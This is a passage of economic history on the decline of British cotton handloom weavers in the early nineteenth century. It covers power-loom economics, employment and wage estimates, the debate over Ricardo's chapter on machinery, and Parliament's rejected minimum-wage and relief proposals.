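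Short booms also made the trade look healthier than it was. Preston History's *Social and Political Leadership in Preston 1820-60* quotes a local newspaper report from July 1836 that demand for handloom weavers had scarcely ever been so brisk. Manufacturers were taking work, mostly common cloth, from house to house to find weavers. A sixteen-year-old in Preston that summer could easily have thought that weaving would provide a living.

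Older weavers knew they could not rely on the trade. One of them, John Lennon, told the parliamentary committee of 1834 that masters were cutting wages even though the demand for labour was increasing. By June 1837, about 1,050 Preston looms were idle following a spinners' strike. Lennon told a mass meeting that a prudent man could never again rely on the handloom for a decent livelihood, and the mayor urged a deputation of weavers to find other work. But by September very few were without work, so anyone who had followed the mayor's advice might have regretted it by the autumn, at least for a while.

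### Why manufacturers still gave out yarn

Manufacturers had good reasons to stop using cottage weavers. Hickson reported that in Manchester, handloom weavers in a factory would finish 100 warps in the time the same number of home weavers took to finish 50. A Belfast manufacturer told Hickson he would need 400 country weavers to match 100 handlooms in his own factory. Export merchants cared so much about punctual delivery that they might turn down a slower manufacturer even if he was 5% cheaper.

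What the cottage weaver offered in return was a loom that cost the manufacturer nothing when it stood idle. Allen's model mill cost £4,531 to build and equip, or about £45 a loom. An investor who wanted the money back over ten years with a 15% return needed each loom to earn this much a year:

£45.3 × 0.15 ÷ (1 − 1.15⁻¹⁰) = about £9

The capital cost of a power loom came to 42d. a week, whether the loom ran or not. At the hand weavers' pay of 1820, a power loom of the early 1820s saved roughly 113d. in wages for each week it worked, so it had to run for at least 37% of the year (42 ÷ 113) to cover that cost. If a manufacturer needed the extra cloth for less than about four and a half months a year, hand weavers were cheaper, even before he paid for power and dressing. With the faster loom of 1826 and the pay of 1830, the saving rose to about 165d. a week, and the break-even point fell to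 three months.

A mill owner could therefore keep his power looms busy all year and give out yarn to cottage weavers when orders were high. Preston History calls the town's handloom weavers an "elastic external organ" of the mills, which could grow or shrink without disrupting the regular workforce. In the 1837 debate, the Manchester MP Mark Phillips said that a slump hit the weavers before any other workers. As soon as the market fell, the masters told them that there was no more work and they must wait.

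In September 1847 a Preston newspaper reported that handloom weaving was unusually brisk while the cotton mills were depressed. If hand weavers had only been taking work the mills could not handle, they should have been idle first. Some must have been making goods with a market of their own, such as fancy cloths that sold in quantities too small to keep a power loom busy.

Many employers of hand weavers had no mill. Of 188 Preston cotton firms recorded between 1815 and 1869, 60 were manufacturers without a mill when first mentioned, and only 15 of those later moved into one. Such firms needed only an office or a warehouse. Preston built hardly any mills between 1826 and the early 1840s, and small putting-out firms multiplied in those years. Mill building then boomed, with eight new factories under way or just finished in 1845.

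Hickson had another explanation for the continuing demand. After seeing 620 power looms in one room at Mottram in Cheshire, he was surprised that hand weavers had any work left. He concluded that the power loom had created a market for its own cheap cloth and left the demand for handwoven cotton nearly as great as before. That could explain why hand weavers still had work, but not why it paid so badly, unless more people wanted the work than manufacturers needed.

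#### After 1850

Britain still had 23,000 cotton handloom weavers in 1856, according to Wood's figures, and four of Preston's small putting-out firms lasted beyond 1851. Hand weaving was less unusual then than a comparison with cotton mills suggests. Timmins (1993), in *The Last Shift*, a history of the trade's decline in Lancashire, relates it to a broader theme in writing on British industry, that only a few sectors used steam-powered machinery in the mid-nineteenth century and relatively few people worked in factories.

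### Dying out or moving on

Between 1831 and 1850 the number of cotton handloom weavers in Britain fell by 200,000. Nobody recorded how many died while still weavers and how many found other work, but Wood's figures allow a rough estimate.

Joining his figures with straight lines gives about 2.4 million years of weaving work over the period. If weavers' ages were evenly spread and their working lives lasted thirty years, one in thirty would die or retire each year. An older workforce would lose more, perhaps one in twenty. The table assumes nobody took up the trade after 1831.

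| Period | Fall in handloom weavers | Deaths and retirements | Left for other reasons | New cotton factory jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–39 | 105,000 | 50,000–75,000 | 30,000–55,000 | 72,000 |
| 1839–50 | 95,000 | 30,000–45,000 | 50,000–65,000 | 72,000 |
| Whole period | 200,000 | 80,000–120,000 | 80,000–120,000 | 144,000 |

Ageing and a lack of recruits could thus account for about 40% to 60% of the fall, and departures for the rest. The estimate for departures is a minimum, because some newcomers joined after 1831, and for each of them another weaver must have left. If Baines was right that the decline had not begun by 1834, even more must have left.

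Leaving the trade also seems to have become more important over time. In the 1830s, half or more of the fall in the number of weavers could have happened because old weavers were not replaced. After 1839, deaths and retirements explain less than half of the fall. In both periods there were enough new factory jobs for everyone who left, though most of the jobs in the second period came after 1847, and many went to people who had never woven by hand.

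The estimate does not show the ages of those who left, but Hickson's impression was that young men were leaving and old men were not. Many of those who left were probably sons and daughters who had worked the family's second and third looms. A household could send two or three of them to the mills and still have a handloom weaver in it.

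## What other workers gained

Many weavers' children found work in the mills that were taking over their parents' trade. These jobs are an example of compensation, the work and pay that automation creates elsewhere. It may go to other people, in other places, and may come years later.

Wood's figures for factory workers and handloom weavers add up to 168,000 people in British cotton in 1788 and 427,000 in 1831. The total then fell by nearly a quarter, to 330,000 in 1847, before rising to 455,000 in 1862. Acemoglu and Johnson give 336,000 for 1820, but the numbers in their table add up to 366,000.

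Between 1831 and 1847 the factories added 90,000 jobs while handloom weaving lost 187,000, or about one new job for every two lost. If combined employment grew steadily between the later years for which Wood gives figures, it returned to its 1831 level in about 1859.

Employment may have fallen less than this. The mills were depressed in 1847, and by 1850 the industry employed only 13% fewer people than in 1831. Wood's estimate of 240,000 handloom weavers in 1831 is also doubtful. If there were really 200,000, employment fell by 15% and recovered in about 1853. On either estimate, a weaver who was thirty in 1831 would have been in his fifties before the industry employed as many people again.

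### Pay inside the industry

Factory workers in British cotton earned an average of 121 pence a week in 1806 and 124 pence in 1820. Multiplying pay by the number of workers gives a rough total of pay for everyone in the industry, including handloom weavers. The last row of the table uses pay for 1830.

| Year | Workers | Average weekly pay | Total weekly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 274,000 | 201d. | £229,000 |
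| 1820 | 366,000 | 108d. | £164,000 |
| 1831 | 427,000 | 95d. | £169,000 |

The industry employed a third more people in 1820 than in 1806 and paid them 28% less in total. Factory workers' total weekly pay rose by about £20,000, while handloom weavers' fell by £85,000. The fall is probably overstated, because Wood's pay series describes good weavers. Even if the average loom brought in only 40% as much as his series shows, the weavers lost £34,000 a week, well over what the factory workers gained.

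Successful mill owners made very large profits, and customers, many of them abroad, got cheaper cloth. But clothing made up only about 8% of a working family's spending in the budget Allen uses for his price index. If the price of all clothing had halved, the family would have saved 4% of its spending.

### Cheaper cloth and the number of jobs

A labour-saving machine can still add jobs to its industry if cheaper goods sell in much larger quantities. Demand elasticity measures how strongly sales rise when the price falls. With an elasticity of 2, a 1% cut in price raises sales by about 2%.

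Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simple model to explain employment in American textiles, steel and car-making. The number of workers equals the amount of cloth sold divided by the amount each worker makes. Competition keeps the price equal to the cost of the labour in the cloth, so if wages stay the same, the price falls as fast as output per worker rises. For small changes, this gives:

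% change in jobs = (demand elasticity − 1) × % change in output per worker

Jobs therefore increase if the elasticity is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1. Suppose that output per worker doubles and the price halves. With an elasticity of 2, customers buy four times as much cloth and the industry needs twice as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5, they buy about 41% more and employment falls by 29%.

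Bessen's estimates of the price elasticity of demand for American cotton cloth, which he calls very rough, are 2.13 in 1810 and 0.02 in 1995. He explains the drop by the different uses people have for cloth. They will pay a lot for a first set of clothes, but will buy cloth for curtains only when it is cheap. While cloth is expensive, each price cut makes more of these uses affordable. Once people have nearly all the cloth they want, further cuts have little effect on how much they buy.

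In the nineteenth century, output per worker in American cotton textiles rose almost thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry hired more people. The number of production workers in American mills weaving cotton and artificial fibres later fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though Bessen attributes some of the loss to imports.

British figures for the early years look similar. Annual imports of raw cotton grew more than elevenfold between 1791–95 and 1831–35, from 26 million pounds to 300 million, while employment in the industry roughly doubled. Lower prices were part of the reason, but the population was also growing, and exporters found new markets, which raised cotton goods from 6% of British exports in 1784–86 to 42% in 1814–16.

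Strong demand for cloth did not protect the handloom weavers, because power looms could supply the extra cloth. Bessen's formula applies to machines that help workers make more. He writes that if a machine completely replaces the workers in an occupation, demand for the product no longer affects their employment. He thinks complete replacement is rare. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 American census, he finds only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

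The formula also assumes steady wages, but the weavers' wages had collapsed before most of them were out of work. This may help explain why employment dipped after 1831. In 1830 a hand weaver earned about 37½d. for a piece of shirting, and a power-loom minder about 10d. Switching to the power loom cut the cost of a piece by 27½d. at most, before the manufacturer paid for the machine and its power. At the hand weavers' 1806 pay, the saving would have been 110d. Either way, the switch removed more than 80% of the weaving labour. By the 1830s, factories were eliminating a great deal of work without making cloth much cheaper, so customers had less reason to buy more of it.

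### Why mechanised spinning had helped weavers

Spinning machines made yarn cheap when nobody yet had a useful machine for weaving it. In Wood's figures, the British cotton industry gained 56,000 handloom weavers and 23,000 factory jobs between 1788 and 1801.

The historians J. L. and Barbara Hammond, whom Acemoglu and Johnson quote, thought workers stopped resisting spinning machines after the riots of 1779 because growing trade soon absorbed the people the machines displaced. The Hammonds add that many economists of the time came to expect every new machine to be equally painless.

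The power loom did not create comparable work in other stages of production. More weaving required more yarn, but machines already made the yarn. Factory spinning gained only 18,000 jobs between 1820 and 1833, growing from 115,000 to 133,000. Cloth printers were also using machinery by then. Cloth was still sewn by hand, which must have created some work for needlewomen, but much of the cloth was exported and many families made their own clothes.

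### The hand spinners

The mechanisation of spinning was painless only for people who could take up weaving or get into a mill. According to Schneider's *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, about 700,000 people in Britain, or 8% of the population, spun wool, flax or cotton by hand around 1770. Nearly all were women and children. An earlier paper from the same research, *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution*, gives the figure as up to 20% of all women and children. By 1851, the new textile factories employed less than 1% of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

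The new jobs were also far from many hand spinners, who lived all over the country, especially in East Anglia and the West Country. The first mills were beside fast rivers in areas such as the Peak District. Humphries and Schneider estimate in *Stranded spinsters* (2018) that factory pay in the 1790s was about double the average that hand spinners had earned over the century. But a labourer's wife in Suffolk could not take a mill job in Derbyshire unless her family moved, and the mills had few jobs for her husband.

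Hand spinning paid badly, but its loss still mattered to poor families. The historian Craig Muldrew estimated that spinning often provided more than a third of a poor family's income. Humphries and Schneider, in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, think his pay figures are too high, because several come from pamphlets by people with an interest in the trade. *Wages at the Wheel* (2019) adds more than 1,500 observations and again finds low pay. It also finds that many women spun full-time when there was fibre to spin and little other work, so spinning brought in money in months when their families had few other ways to earn.

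Britain had no national unemployment figures, so Schneider compared descriptions of local work at different dates. In Arthur Young's travel books from around 1770, work for women was widely available, and more than half of the places he described had spinning. Frederick Eden's 1797 survey of the poor named only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. The Poor Law Commissioners heard from 1,563 parishes in the early 1830s. Women had little or irregular work in 34% of them and none in 14%.

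Schneider also matched places that appear in both Young's books and the later survey. More than 40% of them had spinning around 1770, and none reported it in the 1830s, when half had little or only irregular work for women. Farms in some areas were also hiring fewer people, so spinning machines did not cause all of this shortage of work. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning without being asked. Eden's results suggest that the worst came after 1797, when machines were replacing hand spinners of wool and flax as well as cotton.

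The Economist's *The jobs apocalypse* (2026) contradicts this account. It says that new technology has never spread fast enough to put large numbers of people out of work for long, that British unemployment was generally modest during the Industrial Revolution, and that employment rose from 4.5 million people in 1760 to 12 million in 1860. Employment grew largely in line with population, however, and the increase is weak evidence about women who had combined spinning with farm work and had no formal job to lose. Schneider's parish reports are better evidence about these women, although an unemployment rate can't be calculated from them.

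The Hammonds' account can still be right about Lancashire, where a spinner's family could take up weaving. Weavers in the golden age earned good money from cheap machine-made yarn while women in other counties lost their income from spinning.

### Real wages across the economy

Workers outside textiles may have gained from a more productive economy, but historians disagree about how much. Charles Feinstein estimated that average real wages in Britain rose by 21% between 1815 and 1851, or about 0.5% a year. Allen put the rise at 25% (about 0.6% a year) and Gregory Clark at 51% (about 1.2% a year).

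Allen, Feinstein and Clark agree closely about money wages, and Allen uses Feinstein's figures. In Clark's averages for England, a builder's helper earned 29.8d. a day in the 1810s and 29.0d. in the 1840s. Because money wages were so flat, any rise in real wages had to come from falling prices. Prices would need to fall by 17% to produce Feinstein's gain and by 34% to produce Clark's.

Bread matters most because working families spent so much of their income on it. If bread takes 30% of a budget, and one historian estimates that its price fell by 40% while another estimates 20%, that difference alone puts their price indexes 6 percentage points apart.

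Clark estimates bread prices from wheat prices because the Navy's accounts suggested that wheat made up 92% of the cost of bread. Shop prices for bread followed wheat prices less closely than that share would imply, which he took as a sign that bakers were selling worse bread.

Allen's *Pessimism Preserved* (2007) rejects this conclusion and uses the shop prices. By Allen's account, the Navy left out the cost of buildings and equipment, which was considerable for small bakeries. Better milling and more competition had made flour cheaper relative to wheat. A 1757 reform had also ended a system in which local magistrates let bakers charge high mark-ups. Clark replied that even with buildings and equipment included, the costs of making bread did not predict its price.

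Clark and Allen also disagreed about how much of people's budgets went to bread. Clark at first put the share at 18.5%, relying partly on a political pamphlet from 1734, while Allen put bread and flour together at 28.5%. Allen then worked out how much wheat the country would have eaten at each share, and found that Clark's figure implied far less than was available. Clark later raised his figure to about 30%, which gave more weight to his doubtful bread prices.

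Allen's case is stronger, because he has actual prices for a loaf of fixed quality, and Clark has no direct evidence that bread got worse. Real wages therefore probably rose by closer to 25% than 51%. Clark takes a much more favourable view of the Industrial Revolution. In *The macroeconomic aggregates for England, 1209–2008* (2010), he finds that real wages grew faster than output per person, and that until recently unskilled workers gained more from modern growth than anyone else.

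Historians disagree less about when real wages rose than about how much. Acemoglu and Johnson find that real wages across the economy hardly rose until well into the 1810s on Clark's figures, or until the middle or late 1820s on Feinstein's and Allen's. Most historians agree that they grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s. On all three sets of figures, weavers' pay had collapsed before workers in general were much better off.

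### Ricardo's change of mind

The economist David Ricardo had expected workers to gain from machinery, and the first edition of his *Principles of Political Economy* (1817) mentioned no harm to them. When the writer John Barton argued to him in May that year that machines could reduce the demand for labour, Ricardo replied that no new machine "entirely supersedes the use of the labor of man". In 1819 he still told his fellow MPs that machines did not reduce the need for workers. For the third edition, in 1821, he added a chapter called "On Machinery" and wrote that his opinions had "undergone a considerable change".

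He now argued that switching to machines can make an employer richer while leaving him less to spend on wages. In an invented example that follows his reasoning, an employer starts the year with £1,000 worth of food and clothing, which he uses to pay 100 workers £10 each. They produce £1,100 worth of the same goods. He consumes the £100 profit and has £1,000 left to hire 100 workers again.

One year he has half of them build a machine, and he ends the year with a machine worth £550 and £550 worth of food and clothing. After consuming his usual £100, he still owns £1,000, but only £450 of it is food and clothing. That pays for only 45 workers, so the other 55 lose their jobs. Ignoring wear on the machine, the 45 need to make only £550 worth of goods with it to replace their wages and give him the same profit. He is as well off as before, although his business produces half as much food and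 clothing.

Ricardo did not want to stop people from using machines. His example assumed a sudden change, and he thought that in practice employers usually paid for machines gradually out of new savings. Acemoglu and Johnson also cite a reading of the chapter in which higher productivity eventually leads to more saving and so to more demand for labour, which would compensate workers, though it might come late.

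Nobody has shown that the weavers changed Ricardo's mind. Acemoglu and Johnson think it likely, because he joined a parliamentary committee on the Poor Laws in 1819, when the weavers were protesting loudly. Several historians instead point to Barton, whose reasoning resembles the new chapter. Ricardo had rejected Barton's argument in 1817, but he may have come to accept it later. Weavers' pay had also fallen a long way by 1819, when Ricardo was still defending machinery.

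Ricardo's argument does not fit the weavers' case very well either. At about £45 a loom, including its share of the mill, Britain's 14,150 power looms of 1820 had cost roughly £640,000. On Wood's figures, handloom weavers earned about £5 million that year. Manufacturers had spread their spending on power looms over more than a decade, so it cannot have used up much of the money available for wages. Ricardo was right that machines can hurt workers, but the weavers suffered mainly for reasons other than the one he gave.

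### New tasks and bargaining power

Acemoglu and Johnson explain the slow gains by distinguishing average productivity, which is output per worker, from marginal productivity, which is the output one more worker would add. Suppose ten hand weavers make 20 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh with a loom would add two. Four minders with eight power looms make 48 pieces, or 12 each, but a fifth minder would add almost nothing because she would have no loom to mind. The owner has no reason to raise pay to attract her, even though average productivity is six times as high.

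In their view, automation helps workers most when it comes with new tasks that only people can do. They think such tasks became important with the railways in the 1830s and common after about 1850, as industry needed more people for design, repair and clerical work. Workers also had little bargaining power in the early decades. Fewer than 10% of men could vote before 1832, and workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. Later in the century, more men could vote and unions could negotiate over pay.

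In Noahpinion's *Book review*, the economics writer Noah Smith criticises a longer version of this argument in Acemoglu and Johnson's book *Power and Progress*. He asks how Acemoglu and Johnson know which inventions created more tasks than they removed. They count the telegraph as helpful, for example, but it replaced messengers as well as creating jobs for operators. If the only evidence is that wages later rose, the theory explains very little. Smith also thinks they define power so broadly that it could account for any result.

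Smith argues instead that wages grew slowly because productivity did. He quotes the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who estimated that output per worker in Britain rose by only about 16% between 1770 and 1820, and real wages by about 12%. Crafts found that the share of national income going to profits had grown much larger by 1860, but mostly because landowners' share fell, while labour's share changed little. The Economist agrees that productivity grew slowly, and also blames war and tariffs on imported grain for making food expensive.

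This explanation works well for the economy as a whole, where there was little extra output to share, but not for cotton, where output per worker rose sharply and factory pay hardly moved. Weak bargaining power may have been part of the reason, but mills could also find plenty of people willing to work for about 120d. a week, because so many families earned less at the handloom.

Smith points out that Chinese garment workers used later versions of the same textile machines while their wages rose rapidly. Wages were also rising throughout China, so clothing factories had to compete with other employers for workers. Lancashire mills faced much less such competition before the 1830s.

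## What Parliament and the parishes did

Cotton weavers began asking Parliament for help around 1800, when their pay was still high. Over the next forty years Parliament passed two arbitration acts that hardly worked, rejected a legal minimum wage several times and held one inquiry after another, but pay kept falling.

### Arbitration, 1800–1804

The Arbitration Act of 1800 let weavers and employers take wage disputes to arbitrators, whose decisions the law would enforce. Both sides had petitioned for it. According to *The Industrial Revolution*, the act failed because trade was too unsettled for any agreed rate to last. A later inquiry heard that before 1811 the price of weaving could move by 30% within a month.

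Some employers also made sure the act failed. According to Hansard, George Rose, an MP who took up the weavers' case, told the Commons in February 1804 that masters had named arbitrators who lived 300 miles away and arranged meetings at the same distance. No weaver could travel that far to argue over the price of a piece. Parliament amended the act later that year, but the new version worked no better.

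Weavers had little chance of bargaining for themselves. Parliament's Combination Act of 1800, in force until 1824, restricted workers' freedom to organise. Weavers still went on strike in 1808 and 1818.

### The minimum wage bill of 1808

Hansard records a February 1808 petition to Parliament from people in and around Oldham about a fall in wages that they called "unprecedented in the most afflicting times heretofore known". On 19 May, Rose asked the Commons for leave to bring in a minimum wage bill. It would have set a minimum price for a given quantity of weaving, but only in places that had petitioned. Rose said he was not convinced of the principle, but that the weavers wanted the bill and their employers had agreed to it.

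Nearly all the other speakers in Hansard's report of the debate opposed Rose. Davies Giddy said that weaving had once paid so well that too many people had taken it up, and that a minimum wage would tempt parents to bring up still more children as weavers. Sir Robert Peel, a cotton manufacturer, blamed the closing of foreign markets during the war and expected masters to dismiss workers if they had to pay them more. The Chancellor of the Exchequer thought masters would keep only the best weavers. Rose dropped the bill the same day.

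Giddy and Peel were probably right about much of the cause, since overcrowding in the trade and the war explain the early fall in pay better than the power loom does, but neither offered another remedy.

Employers were less hostile to a minimum wage than Peel suggested. *The Industrial Revolution* blames small masters for cutting prices, but a witness quoted in the same book said that Bolton's smaller manufacturers had petitioned for a minimum and that very few people there objected. A select committee nevertheless reported firmly against it. Twenty years later, according to Hansard, the MP Charles Grant cited such verdicts to oppose another petition for a minimum.

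The weavers kept petitioning Parliament. The Commons left a petition from Lancaster lying on the table in February 1809, after Giddy, according to Hansard, proposed dismissing it at once out of kindness to the petitioners. In June 1811 another committee rejected all the requests it considered from Manchester, Bolton and Scotland, including one for public money. The committee said in its report, printed in Hansard's *On Petition of Several Weavers, &c*, that grants to people in "temporary distress" would raise unlimited expectations and upset the balance of employment between trades, but the distress lasted another thirty years.

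In 1812 some weavers discovered that an Elizabethan statute already allowed magistrates to set wages, and they asked the magistrates to use it. Parliament responded by repealing the wage clauses in 1813. Several Lancashire towns petitioned against the repeal, but *The Industrial Revolution* finds no sign that the Commons looked any further into its likely effect on the weavers.

### Riots and charity in 1826

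In April 1826, during the worst slump the trade had known, crowds in east Lancashire went from mill to mill breaking power looms. In a few days they destroyed more than 1,000, about 2% of Britain's total, and soldiers shot and killed six people at Chatterton. The Open University interprets the attacks as a desperate message to the government, because the crowds tried to spare people and other property.

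Some manufacturers then agreed to pay a standard rate, which they admitted was a starvation wage. Rivals outside the agreement could undercut it, so the manufacturers in it asked William Huskisson, President of the Board of Trade, to make a minimum rate compulsory, but he refused.

Most of the help came from private donors. That December, a speaker in the Lords said the public had never given money so readily, according to Hansard. The Select Committee on Emigration credited these donations with preventing immediate famine and perhaps riots. Parish funds were nearly exhausted in many places, and the poorest householders who paid the poor rate, the tax for poor relief, now needed relief themselves.

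According to Hansard, one member of the Commons argued that the weavers' situation justified a grant of public money, because Parliament could not undo improvements to the power loom and hand weavers could not become power-loom weavers.

### The emigration plan of 1827

The committee on emigration proposed spending £75,000 to move more than 1,200 families of handloom weavers to North America. A charity, the Manufacturers' Relief Committee, offered £25,000, provided the other £50,000 came from elsewhere.

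The cost works out at about £62 10s. a family, nearly two years' earnings for a household with two handlooms at the average pay of 1830. The families would have included 6,000 to 7,000 people, many of them young children. If each family had two weavers, as the number of looms in Manchester homes suggests, the plan would have removed about 2,400 weavers, or 1% of Britain's 240,000.

Even that 1% reduction might not have lasted. If the earlier estimate of about 8,000 deaths and retirements a year is right, the trade was already losing 2,400 weavers every four months, and new people were replacing them. To raise piece rates, a scheme would have had to move far more people and discourage others from taking their places. Moving a fifth of the weavers at the same cost per person would have taken £1.5 million.

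The government never asked Parliament for the £50,000. On 21 May 1827 John Maxwell, who presented a petition about emigration, asked the ministers what they intended to do. George Canning, the prime minister, replied that trade had gradually improved and that, according to reports he had received, everyone willing to work now had a job. He had asked the committee that morning whether it still wanted the money, and its members had said no. The committee's leading spokesman, Robert Wilmot-Horton, agreed in the debate that the urgent distress had ended, according to Hansard.

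It is surprising that the committee accepted this, because its own report had said that a revival of trade was unlikely to bring back the weavers' work. The recovery had given people cloth to weave, but not enough pay to live on. Canning himself admitted that wages were not high, and near Colne a family that could earn 11s. 10d. a week in the slump of 1826 could earn only 10s. 6d. in 1829.

### The select committees and Maxwell's bill

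In March 1834, petitioners from Bolton asked Parliament for an inquiry and for local boards to settle weaving prices. The masters in Glasgow had already set up such a board voluntarily. Colonel Robert Torrens, who presented the petitions, said that power looms benefited society but ruined hand weavers, and that the public had a duty to relieve people who suffered for its benefit. Hansard reports general sympathy, though Mark Philips, a member for Manchester, warned against encouraging hopes that Parliament could not fulfil.

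Select committees took evidence in 1834 and 1835. The second committee recommended a minimum wage and gave five causes of the weavers' distress: machinery, wartime taxes, changes to the currency that made those taxes heavier, exports of British yarn, and competition arising from low profits.

Only 15 of the committee's 67 members voted to adopt its report, according to John Bowring, an MP on the committee who opposed the recommendation. Ten voted against, and the other 42 were absent. Maxwell told the House that only four members objected to the principle. He and Bowring could both be right if the other six opponents disliked the details, but Maxwell's figure made the committee sound more united than it was.

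John Fielden, the Todmorden manufacturer and MP, was behind the bill that followed, and Maxwell asked for leave to introduce it on 28 July 1835. According to speakers in Hansard, manufacturers in each district would draw up a table of prices for a fixed period, and the law would make it binding on all the others. One supporter, William Williams, denied that this was a minimum wage, because the manufacturers would set the prices. Henry Labouchere answered that a minimum was the whole purpose of the bill. He was right, because no employer could pay less than the table's prices, whoever set them.

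The House voted 129 to 41 against letting Maxwell introduce the bill. Charles Poulett Thomson, the minister responsible for trade, wanted what he called a delusion ended as early as possible. He said that if Parliament fixed wages in one trade, it would have to fix them in all trades, and the price of goods too.

William Gillon, who supported the bill, challenged the government to offer money instead. Parliament had recently voted £20 million to compensate slave owners in the West Indies, and Gillon said he would gladly second a motion to give the weavers the same. Another speaker said that 800,000 people lived by weaving of all kinds, so the grant would have come to £25 each, about 21 months' pay at the 5s. 6d. a week that Maxwell quoted.

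#### The weavers' lack of the vote

The Bolton petitioners complained that nobody directly represented them in Parliament. The Reform Act of 1832 had given the vote in towns to men whose homes were worth at least £10 a year in rent, and few weavers can have qualified. The Manchester families in Fielden's 1837 petition spent about £11 a year on rent, fuel, soap and candles together.

Members for weaving towns did have some reason to listen, however. Those who sat for Oldham, Bolton and Preston were among the 41 who voted for the bill. Bowring, whose constituents in Kilmarnock had petitioned for it, promised out of respect for their wishes not to vote. The division list shows that he "paired" with a supporter of the bill, meaning that both men stayed away. The majority was therefore the same as if he had voted against the bill and the supporter had voted for it.

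Manchester had at least 6,000 handloom weavers by Fielden's count, but its two members, Poulett Thomson and Mark Philips, both spoke against the bill. A wider franchise would probably have won the bill more support, but it might still have failed, because its opponents had serious arguments.

### Would a minimum wage have worked?

Supporters of a minimum rate argued that the worst employers set pay for everyone, because the rest had to match their cuts or lose customers. They said a minimum that bound every employer would let the better ones pay more. The failed agreement of 1826 is good evidence for this, because the manufacturers who tried to hold a standard rate said undercutting was the problem.

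Gillon added that a minimum might let weavers work shorter hours and so reduce the glut of cloth their long days helped cause.

Opponents answered that a law could not create more work. If cloth cost more, customers would buy less of it, and some weavers would lose their jobs. A rough calculation for the years before power looms mattered suggests that both sides had a point. Allen's piece of printer's cloth sold for 279d. in 1800–14. Suppose the weaver got 70d. of this and a minimum raised his share to 80d., with the customer paying the difference:

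rise in the price of cloth = 10 ÷ 279 = 3.6%

fall in sales = 3.6% × 2.13 = 7.6%

change in total pay to weavers = (80 ÷ 70) × (1 − 0.076) = 1.06

The 2.13 is Bessen's estimate of the elasticity of demand for American cotton cloth in 1810, which may not fit British exports. On these numbers, weavers as a group would have gained about 6%, though one in thirteen would have lost his work. If foreign weavers using English yarn had taken enough of the trade to raise the elasticity above about 3.5, the group would have been worse off.

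By 1835 the power loom had made the case for a minimum rate of pay much weaker. Joseph Hume, who opposed the bill, imagined it raising a weaver's pay from 5s. 6d. to 6s. 6d. a week, or an extra 6d. a piece for a weaver making two pieces of shirting a week. A power loom wove about six pieces a week in 1826, so the weekly saving from using one would have risen from 138d. to 174d. At the cost of capital in Allen's model mill, a manufacturer would have needed to run the loom for about 13 weeks a year to justify buying it, instead of 16.

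Bowring made the same objection, arguing that the bill would give "a new premium to the power-loom". Maxwell partly conceded the point in his opening speech, saying that when dearer food pushed wages up, manufacturers inevitably brought in machinery to avoid paying them. Some committee members had wanted to tax machinery as well. Bowring disliked the whole approach but thought they were at least consistent.

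The objection applied less to cloth that the power loom could not yet weave well. Much of the cloth woven in Bolton was of this kind, which may be why so many manufacturers there were willing to accept fixed prices.

#### Evasion

Bowring also expected people to ignore the law. If the listed price was 10s. and a starving weaver could get work only at 9s., he would take it. Employers could change the length, width or quality of a piece to escape that price. Mark Philips said in 1837, according to Hansard, that the weavers who asked for a minimum would be the first to break it, because in a slump they lost their work before anyone else.

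A minimum wage would have been hard to enforce in a trade carried on in thousands of cottages, with more weavers than work. But if everyone had ignored it, it would have given nobody a reason to buy power looms, and so would not have sped up mechanisation.

Bowring's examples came from silk. At Coventry, he said, a price list that all the respectable manufacturers had accepted did not last a week. In London's Spitalfields, magistrates had set silk weavers' pay until Parliament repealed their powers in 1824. Weaving a piece of bandana cost about 50 percent more there than in Manchester, and work moved away. A national rate would have stopped employers from moving work to Manchester to pay less, but Maxwell's bill allowed each district its own prices, so employers could still have moved work to districts where prices were lower.

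Bowring had also seen the aftermath of the rising at Lyons, in France, where officials had approved a minimum rate for silk weavers. Some masters refused to pay it or gave out no work, and the weavers seized the city. Bowring, a committed free trader, told the story as a warning against minimum wages, but it is at least as much a warning against approving a rate with no means of enforcing it.

#### The remedies and the causes

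Poulett Thomson asked how a minimum could cure any of the five causes the committee had listed. It could do nothing about machinery, taxes, the currency or yarn exports. It might have limited price-cutting among employers, but the committee had not shown that this was the main problem by 1835. Fielden was more consistent than the committee, because he had told the House in 1834 that power looms were not to blame for the distress. If that had been true, the strongest argument against his bill would have been wrong.

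The opponents' remedies did not fit their diagnosis much better. Bowring, Hume and Philips wanted to repeal the corn laws. Cheaper bread would have let weavers buy more with 5s. 6d., and freer trade might have increased exports, but neither would have stopped the power loom from undercutting hand weavers. Bowring also advised weavers to go into the power-loom factories, since they were already "half-trained" for the work, but he proposed no money to help them do it.

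Edward Baines, the member for Leeds, thought in 1834 that local boards would do "much good", but a year later he spoke against the bill. He suggested that weavers put their children into other trades. This addressed the overcrowding in weaving directly, but it could only help the next generation.

Parliament eventually changed its mind about minimum wages. In March 1909 an MP said that all parties accepted wage boards with power to fix a minimum in "sweated" trades, where pay was very low (Hansard, 1909). By then, 74 years after Maxwell's defeat, cotton handloom weaving had practically disappeared.

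### Poor relief and the loom

Parishes did more than Parliament to keep weavers alive. *The Industrial Revolution* says that after 1813 cotton weavers became used to receiving allowances from the poor rates on top of their wages. Even in better years around 1820, many in east Lancashire depended on this money.

The usual objection to allowances was that they kept wages low. Suppose a family needs 10s. a week, earns 6s. and gets 4s. from the parish. If the manufacturer cuts the family's earnings to 5s. and the parish makes up the difference, the family has no reason to refuse the cut, and ratepayers pay the extra shilling. The Open University says the government used this argument in 1826 to defend its refusal to pay for relief.

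Relief could also keep people in a trade where work regularly ran out. Joseph Fletcher, secretary of the Royal Commission on the weavers, recorded the mayor of Coventry's recollection that the silk ribbon weavers of his youth lived on charity and the poor rates for at least two months a year. Without that money, more of them might have looked for steadier jobs, and employers might have had to pay enough to support them through the slack months.

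But relief was probably a minor reason why cotton weavers stayed. In 1827 the parishes in the worst districts could hardly afford it. Scottish law gave able-bodied people no right to poor relief, yet southern Scotland still had more than 51,000 handloom weavers around 1840. In Belfast, relief work could pay as well as weaving. Several hundred weavers broke stones for the roads there in 1826 at 10d. a day, or 5s. for six days, while in 1835 a whole family earned between 3s. 10d. and 6s. a week by weaving.

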